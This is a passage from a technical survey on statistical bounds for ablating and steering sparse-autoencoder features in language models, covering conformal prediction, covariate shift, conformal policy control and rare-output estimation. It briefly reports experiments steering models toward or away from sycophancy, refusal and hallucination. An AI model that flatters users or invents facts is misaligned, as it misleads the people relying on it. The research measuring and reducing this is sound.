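The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets, so the researcher's own set may give lower coverage. If the prompts are independent and the errors have no ties, the coverage from a randomly drawn calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n + 1 - k$. For $n = 999$ prompts and the 950th smallest error ($k = 950$), the mean coverage is 95% and the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points.

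Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, expresses the same fact through the binomial distribution. The true error rate exceeds $E$ with probability at most

$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n, E) \leq n - k\big) .$$

Setting this to 5% gives $E \approx 6.2\%$, so 95% of calibration sets give coverage of at least 93.8%. Vovk also derives a simpler version from Hoeffding's inequality, but it guarantees only 91.1% here.

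A researcher who wants 95% confidence that the coverage is at least 95% can choose a higher cut-off. With 999 calibration prompts, the cut-off is the 961st smallest error instead of the 950th. This makes the interval a little wider, but the guarantee then applies to all future prompts for which the researcher uses this calibration set.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this stronger guarantee requires independent prompts, not just exchangeable ones. For example, suppose a researcher shuffles a fixed pool of 1,000 different prompts, calibrates on the first 999 and predicts the effect on the last. The prompts are exchangeable, so the interval contains the last prompt's effect in at least 95% of shuffles. But the first 999 prompts determine which one is left, so the coverage for a given calibration set is either 0 or 100%, depending on whether the interval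 contains that prompt's effect.

### An interval of exactly zero

Even with a good calibration set, the misses may all fall on the prompts that matter. The legal-text feature does not fire on 95% of prompts, and zero-ablation cannot change the next token on those. Suppose we predict zero effect for every prompt, which is a sensible guess for a feature that seldom fires. The feature fires on 50 of 999 calibration prompts, and the prediction error on the other 949 is zero. A 90% interval uses the 900th smallest error, which is also zero, so the interval for every new prompt contains only 0.

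This interval is valid because it contains the true effect on at least 95% of prompts, which is more than the guarantee requires. However, it excludes the true effect on every prompt where ablation has any effect. A larger calibration set would not help, because the 9,000th smallest of 9,999 errors would almost certainly be zero too. For token flips, the same problem occurs even at 95% coverage, since 97% of prompts keep their top token.

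Barber and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. A doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

The remedy is to calibrate separately for each kind of prompt. Vovk proves that the coverage guarantee holds within a category if the cut-off comes only from calibration examples in that category. The ranking argument still applies, because exchangeable prompts remain exchangeable when the researcher keeps only those on which the feature fires. If the feature does not fire on a new prompt, the effect is zero. If it fires, the 90% cut-off is the 46th smallest error among the 50 calibration prompts on which the feature fires.

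The drawback is a much smaller calibration set. With 50 prompts, about one calibration set in twenty gives true coverage below 83%, although average coverage over calibration sets is still at least 90%. A 99% interval isn't possible, since it requires at least 99 prompts. Vovk recommends more than about 100 examples per category, which for this feature means running about 2,000 prompts. Calibrating on 999 prompts where the feature fires would mean running about 20,000.

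Separate calibration gives the interval its stated coverage on firing prompts, but the interval may still be uninformative. Ablation changes the top token on 60% of firing prompts. If the predictor can't distinguish these prompts from the rest, predicting "change" is right 60% of the time and predicting "no change" is right 40% of the time. A prediction set with 90% coverage must then usually include both outcomes, which gives the user no information, and only a better predictor can fix this.

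Steering needs a separate calibration for silent prompts, since it edits those too.

### Why no method can cover every prompt

A researcher could go on to split the firing prompts into questions about leases, employment contracts and court rulings. Ideally, every prompt would be its own category, with a coverage of at least 95% for that exact prompt, whatever the distribution of prompts and effects. Vovk and Barber and colleagues, who build on earlier results, show that no useful method can guarantee this. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* adds a rare exception to the distribution:

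1. Suppose a method does guarantee 95% coverage for every prompt under every distribution. Choose any prompt $x$ that has probability zero under the current distribution, and any effect $y$.
2. Change the distribution so that, with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, the draw is the prompt $x$ with the effect $y$. Whenever $x$ now occurs, its effect is $y$.
3. The guarantee also covers the changed distribution, so the interval for $x$ must contain $y$ with a probability of at least 95%.
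4. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a calibration set of $n$ prompts almost never contains the exception. The data then look the same under both distributions, so the interval must contain $y$ with a probability of at least 95% under the original one as well.

Because $y$ could be any effect, the interval has to contain every possible value with this probability. Its expected length is therefore at least 0.95 for a score between 0 and 1, and infinite for an unbounded score. This holds for every distribution in which each single prompt has probability zero, so a method can't give short intervals on average even when the distribution is well-behaved.

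Vovk notes that the result does not apply to a case with a positive probability, which can be its own category. Text is discrete, so every prompt that users might send has a positive probability. This helps with a prompt such as "hello", which may occur hundreds of times in a large sample, but not with a 200-word question about a particular lease, which no calibration set is likely to contain.

A weaker requirement is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of prompts, without naming the groups in advance. A crude way to achieve this is to compute a 99.5% interval for all prompts. It misses at most 0.5% of them, and even if all the misses fell in one group of 5%, they would be only a tenth of that group. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that has to cover all possible groups of that size can produce substantially shorter intervals on average.

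In the example, a 99.5% interval from 999 prompts uses the fifth-largest error as its cut-off. Calibrating on only the 50 firing prompts gives the same cut-off, because the 46th smallest of 50 errors is also the fifth largest and the silent prompts all have zero error. But the 99.5% interval is also applied to silent prompts, where the effect is known to be zero and such a wide interval is unnecessary. Naming the firing prompts as a group in advance avoids this. For named groups that overlap, Barber and colleagues give a method that uses the largest cut-off among the sufficiently common groups that contain the prompt.

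With additional assumptions, for instance that an intervention has similar effects on similar prompts, a method can approach the right coverage for individual prompts as the data grow. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) divides the existing methods into two groups. Methods in the first group change how they measure errors, for example by dividing each error by its expected size for that kind of prompt. If the cut-off for these scaled errors is 2, a prompt with an expected error of 0.01 gets an interval of ±0.02, and one with an expected error of 0.1 gets ±0.2. Methods in the second group keep the errors as they are but give more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new one.

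Min and colleagues bound the gap between the actual and promised coverage for a given kind of prompt by the sum of three terms, which come from errors in estimating the score function, the limited size of the calibration set, and the mismatch between the errors typical of that kind of prompt and those used for calibration. In the zero-interval example, the mismatch accounts for nearly all of the gap, so a larger calibration set could not close it.

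### The largest of 299 effects

A researcher may need only one upper limit that the effects on nearly all prompts stay below, rather than a separate interval for each prompt. The largest effect in a sample can serve as this limit. The effect on a random prompt has at most a 99% chance of falling below the 99th percentile, so the chance that the effects on all $n$ independent prompts do is at most $0.99^n$. For $n = 299$ this is 4.95%, so with 95% confidence, the largest of the 299 effects is at or above the 99th percentile and at most 1% of future prompts will have a larger effect.

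Statisticians call this a tolerance bound, and Vovk traces such bounds to a 1941 paper by Samuel Wilks. It corresponds to split conformal prediction with a predictor that always outputs zero and the largest error as the cut-off. Averaged over samples, the chance that the effect on the next prompt exceeds the largest of 299 effects is at most 1 in 300. The tolerance bound's limit is higher, at 1 in 100, because it has to hold with 95% confidence for the particular sample the researcher has.

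Unlike the bounds on an average effect, this bound doesn't require a score with a known maximum, so the researcher can apply it to raw changes in log-probability without clipping them. If the largest change among 299 firing prompts is 4.2, then with 95% confidence, ablation changes the log-probability by more than 4.2 on at most 1% of firing prompts. The change on those prompts could be any size above 4.2, so the average could still be very large.

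For a feature that fires on 5% of prompts, finding 299 firing prompts takes about 6,000 prompts. If the 299 were drawn from all prompts instead, only about 15 would be firing prompts, so taking their largest effect would be a weaker test. The bound depends only on the largest effect, so a single odd prompt can make it too high to be useful. Using the second-largest effect avoids this, but the same guarantee then requires 473 firing prompts instead of 299.

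### Forecasting side effects before steering

A predictor is most useful if it works without any intervention. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* tests whether the properties of an SAE feature can predict how cleanly it will steer. The study steered with 300 features from each of four models, adding each feature's direction with a coefficient of 1 at the last token of 48-token Wikipedia passages.

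It measured two outcomes for each feature. *Stability* is how consistently steering changes the logits in the same direction across passages. *Collateral spread* is the number of features in a later layer whose activations shift noticeably. The screening test divides this number by the size of the effect on the logits. The predictors included how closely the feature's direction resembles those of other features, how often it fires together with them, and how strongly it directly affects the logits.

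A regression on these properties ranked held-out features fairly well. Depending on the model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.40 to 0.59 for stability and 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of shifted features. Predictions from firing frequency alone were much worse on average. The best single predictor differed between models. In GPT-2 small, it was similarity to other features' directions, whereas in Llama 3.1 8B the direct effect on the logits best predicted collateral spread.

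The test on new passages compared 25 to 32 features predicted to steer cleanly with as many predicted to steer badly, all from a separate pool:

| Model | Stability, predicted clean / bad | Collateral per unit of effect, predicted clean / bad |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
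| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.21 / 0.28 |

The selection improved both outcomes only in GPT-2 small, where the difference in collateral spread was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. The improvement in Llama is the most relevant to larger models, since collateral spread fell by about a quarter while the size of the steering effect stayed the same. In Gemma, collateral spread fell by only 4%. A researcher could reasonably use such a regression to decide which features to test first.

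The forecasts rank features by their average behaviour across passages, but they give no interval for a feature and no prediction for a single prompt. Split conformal prediction could supply an interval for a new feature if it were calibrated on features instead of prompts. With 99 calibration features, using the 95th smallest error as the margin would give 95% coverage for another feature drawn in the same way. The guarantee would not hold for a feature chosen because it has the best forecast in a large dictionary, since that feature would no longer be exchangeable with the others. The intervals would also be wide. If the predictions and outcomes were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.6 would make them only 20% narrower than intervals that ignore the predictors.

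### Deciding whether to intervene on an input

Conformal calibration can also set the rule for when to steer. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) applies this to robots and does not involve dictionary features. A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, and a second model steers it by rewriting the instruction as the task proceeds. Rewriting often helps, but sometimes the robot would have done better with the original instruction.

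The team trained a predictor that uses the first camera image and the instruction to estimate how much steering would improve the success rate. They then collected calibration cases in which steering did harm, and set a threshold at the 90th percentile of the predicted improvement in those cases. The robot receives rewritten instructions only if the predicted improvement reaches the threshold. This is calibration within a category, here the cases in which steering would do harm, so the chance of steering in a new case from that category is at most about 10%.

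| | Steers when harmful | Steers when helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, threshold at zero | 38.9% | 70.2% |
| Simulation, calibrated threshold | 9.3% | 67.8% |
| Real robot, threshold at zero | 61.1% | 100% |
| Real robot, calibrated threshold | 2.2% | 99.6% |

The calibrated rule avoided most of the harmful steering and kept nearly all of the helpful steering. The overall success rate in simulation changed less, from 70.9% when the system always steered to 75.0% with the threshold at zero and 76.0% with the calibrated threshold.

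The 10% limit applies to the share of harmful cases in which the system steers, so more than 10% of its interventions can still do harm. Suppose steering would do harm on 900 of 1,000 inputs and help on the other 100. A rule with the simulated rates would steer on about 84 of the 900 and 68 of the 100, so more than half of its interventions would do harm.

The same rule could decide when to steer with the legal-text feature. A researcher would collect 99 prompts on which steering damages the answer, then steer on a new prompt only if its predicted benefit is above the 90th smallest of the predictions for those 99. If steering damages 5% of answers, the researcher would need to judge about 2,000 steered answers to find 99 such prompts. After that, applying the rule to a new prompt requires no further judgements or trial runs.

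*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) limits the opposite mistake, interfering with an answer that would have been safe anyway, again without dictionary features. While the language model writes, a classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe, and the system blocks any token that would bring this probability below a threshold. If the classifier were perfect, Ville's inequality would limit how often the system interferes with safe answers. Because the classifier is imperfect, the team instead sets the threshold by conformal risk control on a held-out set of safe answers. This limits unnecessary interventions but not the number of unsafe answers that get past the filter.

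Both rules work only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Jeong and colleagues calibrated on altered scenes and reworded instructions to prepare for unfamiliar situations, but they acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of change.

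## When the prompts come from another distribution

A bound on the average effect holds for prompts from the reference distribution, but users may send prompts from a different one. The average effect on their prompts can differ from the reference average by far more than the sampling error that the interval allows for.

### Where the prompts come from

The SAE's training text is the most convenient source of prompts, because the researcher already has it and knows how often each feature fires on it. A bound computed from random passages of this text applies to other random passages of the same length from it, but not to users' questions, on which the feature may fire at a very different rate.

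Asiaee certified circuits on template sentences about Mary and John. A benchmark template like this gives clean scores, but the bound covers only other sentences built the same way. Logged user chats most closely resemble the prompts a deployed model receives, though they still come from past users. The sampling rule also matters. If the researcher draws messages at random, someone who sent 200 messages gets 200 times the weight of someone who sent one.

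Many studies use a fixed list of prompts written or picked by hand, such as the 12 used by Danilov and colleagues. Running all 12 gives the exact average over those prompts, apart from the noise of sampling text. But because nobody drew them at random from a larger population, that average carries no statistical guarantee for a thirteenth prompt, even though the binomial formula will still return an interval.

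In causal inference, transportability is the question of when an effect measured in one population carries over to another. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. In one common pattern, a paper took a finding from a single distribution and stated it more generally.

### A law firm adopts the assistant

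Suppose a law firm starts using the assistant, and the share of prompts on which the legal-text feature fires rises from 5% to 50%. If ablation still changes the top token on 60% of the prompts where it fires, the overall flip rate rises from 3% to $0.5 \times 0.6 = 30\%$. The interval of 2.0% to 4.3% was correct for the old users, and testing more of their prompts would only narrow it around 3%.

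Two general bounds limit such a change. Let $P$ be the reference distribution, $Q$ the new one, and $Y(x)$ the expected score on prompt $x$, between 0 and 1. The average moves by

$$\theta_Q - \theta_P = \sum_x Y(x)\,\big(Q(x) - P(x)\big) .$$

This sum is largest if $Y$ is 1 on every prompt that became more likely and 0 on all others, and it then equals the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. Alternatively, one can write $Q(x)$ as $P(x)$ times the density ratio $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$ and replace each ratio by the largest one. This gives

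$$|\theta_Q - \theta_P| \leq \mathrm{TV}(P, Q), \qquad \theta_Q \leq \Big(\max_x w(x)\Big)\, \theta_P .$$

If only the mix of firing and silent prompts changes, the total variation distance is 0.45. The density ratio is $0.50/0.05 = 10$ for firing prompts and $0.50/0.95 \approx 0.53$ for silent ones. The total variation bound on the new flip rate is 48%, and the density-ratio bound is 30%. The density-ratio bound is exact here because every flip occurs on a firing prompt, where the ratio is 10.

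For steering, the total variation bound can instead be the tighter one. With the earlier figures of 60% changes on firing prompts and 10% on the rest, the average rises from 12.5% to 35%. The density-ratio bound is then 125%, which is useless, while the total variation bound is 57.5%. The density ratio is much better for very rare effects. If an effect occurs on one prompt in 100,000, a total variation distance of 1% allows a thousandfold increase, whereas a largest ratio of 2 allows only a doubling.

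Both bounds are usually too loose to be useful for real collections of text. Very few sentences from a benchmark template also occur among users' questions, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is close to 1. The largest density ratio is infinite if new users can send even one prompt that the reference distribution could not produce.

Both bounds also assume that a given prompt has the same expected score in both places. This holds automatically for an unchanged model and edit if "prompt" means the complete input, including any hidden instructions from the developer, because the model computes the same thing wherever the text came from. But nobody knows the density ratio of complete inputs. Ratios between groups of prompts are easy to measure, since running the model normally on some of the firm's prompts shows how often the feature fires. Using them requires the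 stronger assumption that firing prompts at the firm respond like firing prompts elsewhere. If ablation changes the top token on 80% of the firm's firing prompts, because contracts depend on the feature more than news about lawsuits does, the overall rate is 40%, not 30%.

### Correcting for a known shift

With that assumption, the researcher can bound each group separately and combine the bounds in the new proportions. The 50 firing prompts gave an interval of 45 to 74%, and silent prompts have a flip rate of zero, so both endpoints are halved for the firm, giving 23 to 37%. A researcher who doesn't know the new mix can still claim that the rate is at most 74% under any mix of these two groups.

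Importance weighting, which CIF uses to correct for adaptive sampling, works without distinct groups:

$$\hat{\theta}_Q = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\, Y_i .$$

In the example, each of the 30 flips counts ten times, which gives 30%. The weighted scores can be as large as 10, so Hoeffding's half-width grows from 4.3 to 43 percentage points. Most of that width comes from the usual looseness of Hoeffding's bound, but weighting also loses information. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) mentions a common heuristic for the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, which gives about 190 for these 1,000 prompts.

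Rejection sampling turns the old sample into a smaller one from the new distribution. The researcher keeps each prompt with probability $w(x)/\max w$, which retains all 50 firing prompts and about 50 of the 950 silent ones. The prompts kept are independent draws from the firm's mix, so the exact binomial interval applies to them.

| Method | 95% interval for the firm's flip rate |
|---|---|
| Exact interval plus total variation distance | 0 to 49% |
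| Exact interval times smallest and largest density ratio | 1 to 43% |
| Importance weighting with Hoeffding | 0 to 73% |
| Rejection sampling with exact interval | 21 to 40% |
| Separate bounds for firing and silent prompts | 23 to 37% |

All of these treat the density ratios as known. A common way to estimate them is to train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, since its odds that a prompt is new are proportional to the density ratio. Errors in the ratios bias the result by up to their average size, $\mathbb{E}_P|\hat{w} - w|$. If the classifier gives a ratio of 8 for firing prompts, the estimate is 24%, and scoring more prompts won't correct it. A different problem arises if the classifier can tell the two sources apart almost perfectly, because the ratios are then close to zero for most of the old prompts, and very few of them carry any information about the new users.

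If you can run the model on the firm's prompts, it is normally better to do the ablation on them directly, because a fresh sample from the firm's distribution needs no weights. Reweighting is worthwhile when the firm can share counts but not texts, or when scoring an answer takes a lawyer's time.

### Prediction intervals under a shift

Split conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into an interval for one new prompt, needs a similar correction. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a version that weights the calibration errors. For a new prompt $x$, the weights, as *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) sets them out, are

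$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)} .$$

The method treats the new prompt's unknown error as infinite. The cut-off is the smallest error for which all errors of that size or less have a total weight of at least $1 - \alpha$.

Without weights, the 90% interval for the predictor that always outputs zero contained only zero, because the feature fired on just 50 of the 999 calibration prompts. With weights for the law firm's prompts, the 949 silent prompts have only about half of the total weight, so the cut-off has to be one of the firing prompts' errors, the 41st smallest of the 50. The interval now covers at least 90% of the firm's prompts, but only about 80% of its firing prompts, since the silent half is always covered. Calibrating on firing prompts alone, which uses the 46th smallest error, still gives the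 more useful interval.

A new prompt with a very high density ratio gets an infinite interval. In this example that happens at a ratio of about 111, where the new prompt alone carries more than 10% of the weight. The coverage guarantee also requires the true ratios. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that coverage is only approximate when the ratios are approximate.

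As in the unweighted case, the researcher's own calibration set may give lower coverage than the average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives explicit bounds on this shortfall. It finds that the difficulty of a shift depends on the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the density ratio over old prompts, and on the average ratio among the fraction $\alpha$ of new prompts where it is highest, rather than on the largest ratio. Rare prompts with extreme ratios therefore matter less. For 90% coverage, a ratio of 1,000 on one new prompt in 100,000 adds only about 0.1 to that average. Using these quantities doesn't help at the law firm, because half of the new prompts there have the largest ratio.

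### Every distribution within a stated distance

A researcher who doesn't know the new distribution can specify a set of distributions and bound the worst average that any of them could give. If the set contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.05 from the original, the upper limit for the legal-text feature rises from 4.3% to 9.3%. If it contains every distribution in which no prompt is more than four times as likely as before, the limit is about 17%.

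For graded scores, if the density ratio is at most $\Gamma$, the worst average is the average over the $1/\Gamma$ of prompts with the highest scores, because the worst allowed distribution puts all its weight on them. The two interventions from before both average 0.03. With $\Gamma = 10$, the one that scores 0.03 on every prompt still has a worst average of 0.03, but the one that scores 0.6 on 5% of prompts has a worst average of 0.30.

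The size of the set is an assumption, and old prompts contain no evidence for it. A limit that people can check is probably the most honest choice. For example, if at most 20% of prompts make the feature fire, the flip rate is at most 15%, and anyone running the assistant can monitor whether the 20% limit still holds. The 15% figure again assumes that the intervention affects firing prompts as it did before.

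### A different mix of interventions

The average effect also depends on the intervention distribution, and the same bounds apply when that distribution changes. When Asiaee raised the swap probability on MNIST from 0.1 to 0.5, the fidelity of the best 256-unit network fell from 0.990 to 0.689. A typical trial swapped about 26 units at 0.1 and 128 at 0.5, so the two distributions hardly overlap. The pattern that swaps every unit is $5^{256}$, or about $10^{179}$, times more likely at 0.5. Reweighting the trials at 0.1 could not have predicted the result at 0.5.

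The order of the methods also changed. With 128 units, merging units did better than keeping the most variable ones under mild swaps (0.956 to 0.917). Under severe swaps, the estimates were 0.483 for merging and 0.493 for keeping the most variable units, a difference well within the margin of error.

Asiaee also compared three ways of scoring fidelity, a count of differing predictions and two clipped measures of how far apart the outputs were. At swap probabilities up to 0.2, all the fidelity estimates were between 0.94 and 0.99, and their intervals overlapped. At 0.5, fidelity was 0.674 by differing predictions but 0.578 by clipped KL divergence (a measure of the gap between two probability distributions), and the intervals no longer overlapped. Asiaee recommends reporting results for a few intervention distributions, from weak to strong.

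### Raj's tests outside the original data

Raj's frozen steering settings kept almost all of their effect on new questions from the same datasets. The sycophancy data cover two subjects, politics and language-processing research, so Raj also built a steering direction from one subject and tested it on the other, using the layer and strength already chosen. The effect kept its intended sign in 14 of 16 cases, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 9 of the 16. Among nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median share of the effect that carried over was 46.5%.

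Individual results vary widely around that median. Steering Llama 3.1 away from sycophancy had an effect of 0.264 on research questions and 0.070 on political ones. In Mistral, the effect went from 0.037 in the intended direction to 0.026 in the wrong direction. In Qwen2.5, it grew from 0.036 to 0.085. Halving every effect would therefore be a poor way to allow for a change of subject. Hallucination steering did better. On 150 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it worked as intended in 7 of 8 settings, and all seven effects were clearly different from zero.

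Performance on grade-school mathematics, which the accuracy budgets did not protect, fell by 10 points on average, but the evidence for this loss is limited. Raj tested each setting on only 64 questions, and 14 of the 56 settings had an interval that excluded zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and by more under stronger steering.

Raj selected the settings on questions with two possible answers. When the models wrote freely instead, a judge model scored each behaviour from 0 to 4:

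| Behaviour | Steered against it | Not steered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy responded to steering in both directions. Steering against hallucination made it slightly more common according to the judge, which Raj did not check against human judgments. The table leaves out 12 of 288 prompt comparisons because at least one answer in each never finished. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, where steering against refusal produced endless text on 7 of 24 prompts.

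Reweighting prompts could not have predicted these results, because free writing changes both the prompts and the score. Raj's directions are also contrastive vectors, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how dictionary features would transfer.

### Edits to the discovery prompts

A change of prompts can also alter which components a researcher selects in the first place. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove a guarantee about this step. Their method works with any algorithm that takes a set of examples and returns a circuit, here a set of neurons or connections:

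1. Delete each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, run the algorithm on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Include a component if, with high confidence, the algorithm selects it with probability above a threshold $\tau$. Exclude it if the algorithm leaves it out with probability above $\tau$. Otherwise, abstain.
3. The decision then holds for every dataset that differs from the original by at most $r$ added, removed or replaced examples, where

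$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor .$$

The formula holds because, with probability at least $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, the deletions remove all the edited examples and leave the two datasets identical. The edits can therefore change a component's selection probability by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. If that probability started above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r} \geq 1.5 - \tau$. A majority vote would then still select the component, though a new run with the strict threshold $\tau$ might abstain.

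With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the default for their image models, $r$ is 1. The largest radius they report is 59, at the same threshold but with 99% of the examples deleted each time, which only works with a large dataset. The law firm's shift would replace about 450 of 1,000 prompts.

The same procedure could select dictionary features and guarantee that a few odd prompts did not decide the selection, but it would not bound what ablating those features does on new prompts. Anani and colleagues tested their circuits on shifted data, but those results carry no guarantee. On a harder version of the Mary-and-John task, certified circuits in GPT-2 Small were 91% accurate, compared with 85% for ordinary ones. On an image test where the full network gets 7% right, the certified circuits got 94%. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because each circuit was tested only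 on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

### Steering that changes its own inputs

In a conversation, the intervention itself can cause the shift, because the model's first reply becomes part of its next input and the user responds to it. Suppose steering damages 20% of replies to messages where the legal-text feature fires and 2% of other replies. If the feature fires on 5% of first messages, steering damages 2.9% of first replies. Now suppose steering brings up legal matters in 20% of conversations, and the feature fires on half of the next user messages in those conversations and still on 5% in the rest. The firing rate in the second turn is then 14%, and the damage rate is 4.5%. A bound computed from first messages doesn't cover the second turn. Replaying logged conversations doesn't fix this, because the logged users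 were responding to an unsteered model.

The direct solution is to treat a whole conversation as one observation, steer from the start and score the result. The usual bounds then apply, with the number of conversations as the sample size. But this requires either exposing people to steering whose effects nobody has bounded yet, or using simulated users, whose conversations come from another reference distribution.

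Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, offer a way to use data from a system already known to be safe. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, such as each possible reply. Let $\pi_0$ be the safe policy and $\pi$ the new one. They limit how much likelier than before any reply $a$ to an input $x$ can become:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi(a \mid x),\; \beta\, \pi_0(a \mid x)\big) .$$

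For example, suppose the unsteered model gives three replies with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and steering changes these to 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. With $\beta = 2$, the capped values are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10, which rescale to about 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Capping and rescaling thus reduce the third reply's increase over the unsteered model from tenfold to about threefold.

To choose $\beta$, the method starts from a cap so low that the model behaves as if unsteered, and raises it step by step. At each step, it reweights the losses $L_i$ of past replies by how much likelier the capped policy makes them. It stops before the first cap that violates

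$$\tilde{w}_{\max} B + \sum_i \tilde{w}_i L_i \leq \alpha ,$$

where the weights add up to 1, $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\tilde{w}_{\max}$ allows for the worst case on the next reply. The difficulty with density ratios largely disappears, because the researcher can compute both policies' probabilities. Nobody has to estimate how users' prompts have changed.

The theorem guarantees an expected loss of at most $\alpha + \max(\alpha, B - \alpha)\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap depends on a single calibration example. If replacing one example changes the cap by 2% on average, a target of $\alpha = 5\%$ gives a guarantee of 6.9% when $B = 1$. The theorem assumes exact weights, which take too much computation after several rounds of updating the policy, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. In their hardest test, a small language model proposed sequences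 for a simulated design problem and learned from the results. The cap limited the share of proposals that broke the constraints, which eventually exceeded 80% without it.

They did not test steering or conversations with several turns. Their theory also assumes that the distribution of inputs is stable, which fails from the second turn on. Treating the entire conversation after the user's first message as the action could get around this. The user's part then cancels out of the density ratio, because a user who sees the same text is equally likely to write a given reply whether or not the model was steered. But the ratio multiplies over tokens. If steering makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole text becomes about 17,000 times more likely, so a moderate cap on the ratio would undo most of the steering in a long conversation.

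## Effects too rare for a prompt sample to show

Suppose a researcher steers with the legal-text feature on 3,000 prompts from the reference distribution and checks every answer for a serious side effect, such as an invented court ruling. None of the answers contains one. If the true rate is $\theta$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-\theta)^n$, with $n = 3{,}000$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

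$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If a steered model invents no rulings in a sample of n prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its rate of inventing them is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which approximates the exact binomial limit for zero events. For 3,000 prompts the limit is 0.1%, so ten million uses of the steered model could still produce about 10,000 invented rulings. Lowering the limit to one expected case in ten million uses would take 30 million prompts with no invented rulings.

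### Why a cleverer analysis does not help

No method that uses only independent pass-or-fail results can improve on this limit. Suppose a method reported a limit of 0.05% whenever all 3,000 prompts passed. If the true rate were 0.08%, all 3,000 would still pass 9% of the time, and the method would be wrong each time, so it would not have 95% confidence. The same argument rules out any other limit below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, because the true rate could lie between the two. A Bayesian analysis can give a lower number, but only with a prior that favours low rates.

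Recording probabilities instead of passes and failures doesn't change this by itself. Suppose the side effect is one specific next token, and the model gives it a probability of one in a million on each of the 3,000 prompts. The model could still give that token a probability of 1 on 0.09% of users' prompts, because a sample of 3,000 would include none of those prompts about 7% of the time.

Knowing which prompts could show the effect reduces the number of ablated runs needed. Suppose the feature fires on 3,000 of 60,000 prompts, and zero-ablation never produces the unwanted next token on those 3,000. The other 57,000 need no ablated run, because the feature is already zero there and ablating it changes nothing. The upper limit on the effect's rate is then $3/60{,}000 = 0.005\%$, or up to 500 cases in ten million uses. To get a much lower limit, the researcher has to sample the dangerous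 prompts more often or make an assumption about prompts outside the sample.

### Importance sampling towards the rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low-probability estimation. They studied three small language models, with one, two and four layers, at temperature 0. For each model, they estimated the probability that a random input makes a chosen target token the most probable next token. They used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, Python code tokens, and English and Spanish words. Each distribution draws tokens independently, so the probability $p(x)$ of any input $x$ is known.

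The target tokens had true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which Wu and Hilton measured with about 4.3 billion runs per model and distribution. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most targets even once.

Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution $q$ that produces the target more often, and weights each result to compensate:

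$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\, w(x)\, \mathbf{1}[\text{output is } t] \,\right], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

For example, suppose the model outputs $t$ exactly when an input contains two particular words, which appear independently, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. Ordinary sampling produces such an input once in a million draws on average. If $q$ raises both chances to one half, a quarter of the draws contain both words. Each of these draws has a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^2$, or four in a million, so the weighted average is again one in a million.

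The difficulty is finding a good $q$. Wu and Hilton's first sampler keeps the tokens independent:

1. Start with $q = p$ and draw a batch of inputs.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit. Call this estimate $s_i(x_i)$ for token $x_i$ at position $i$.
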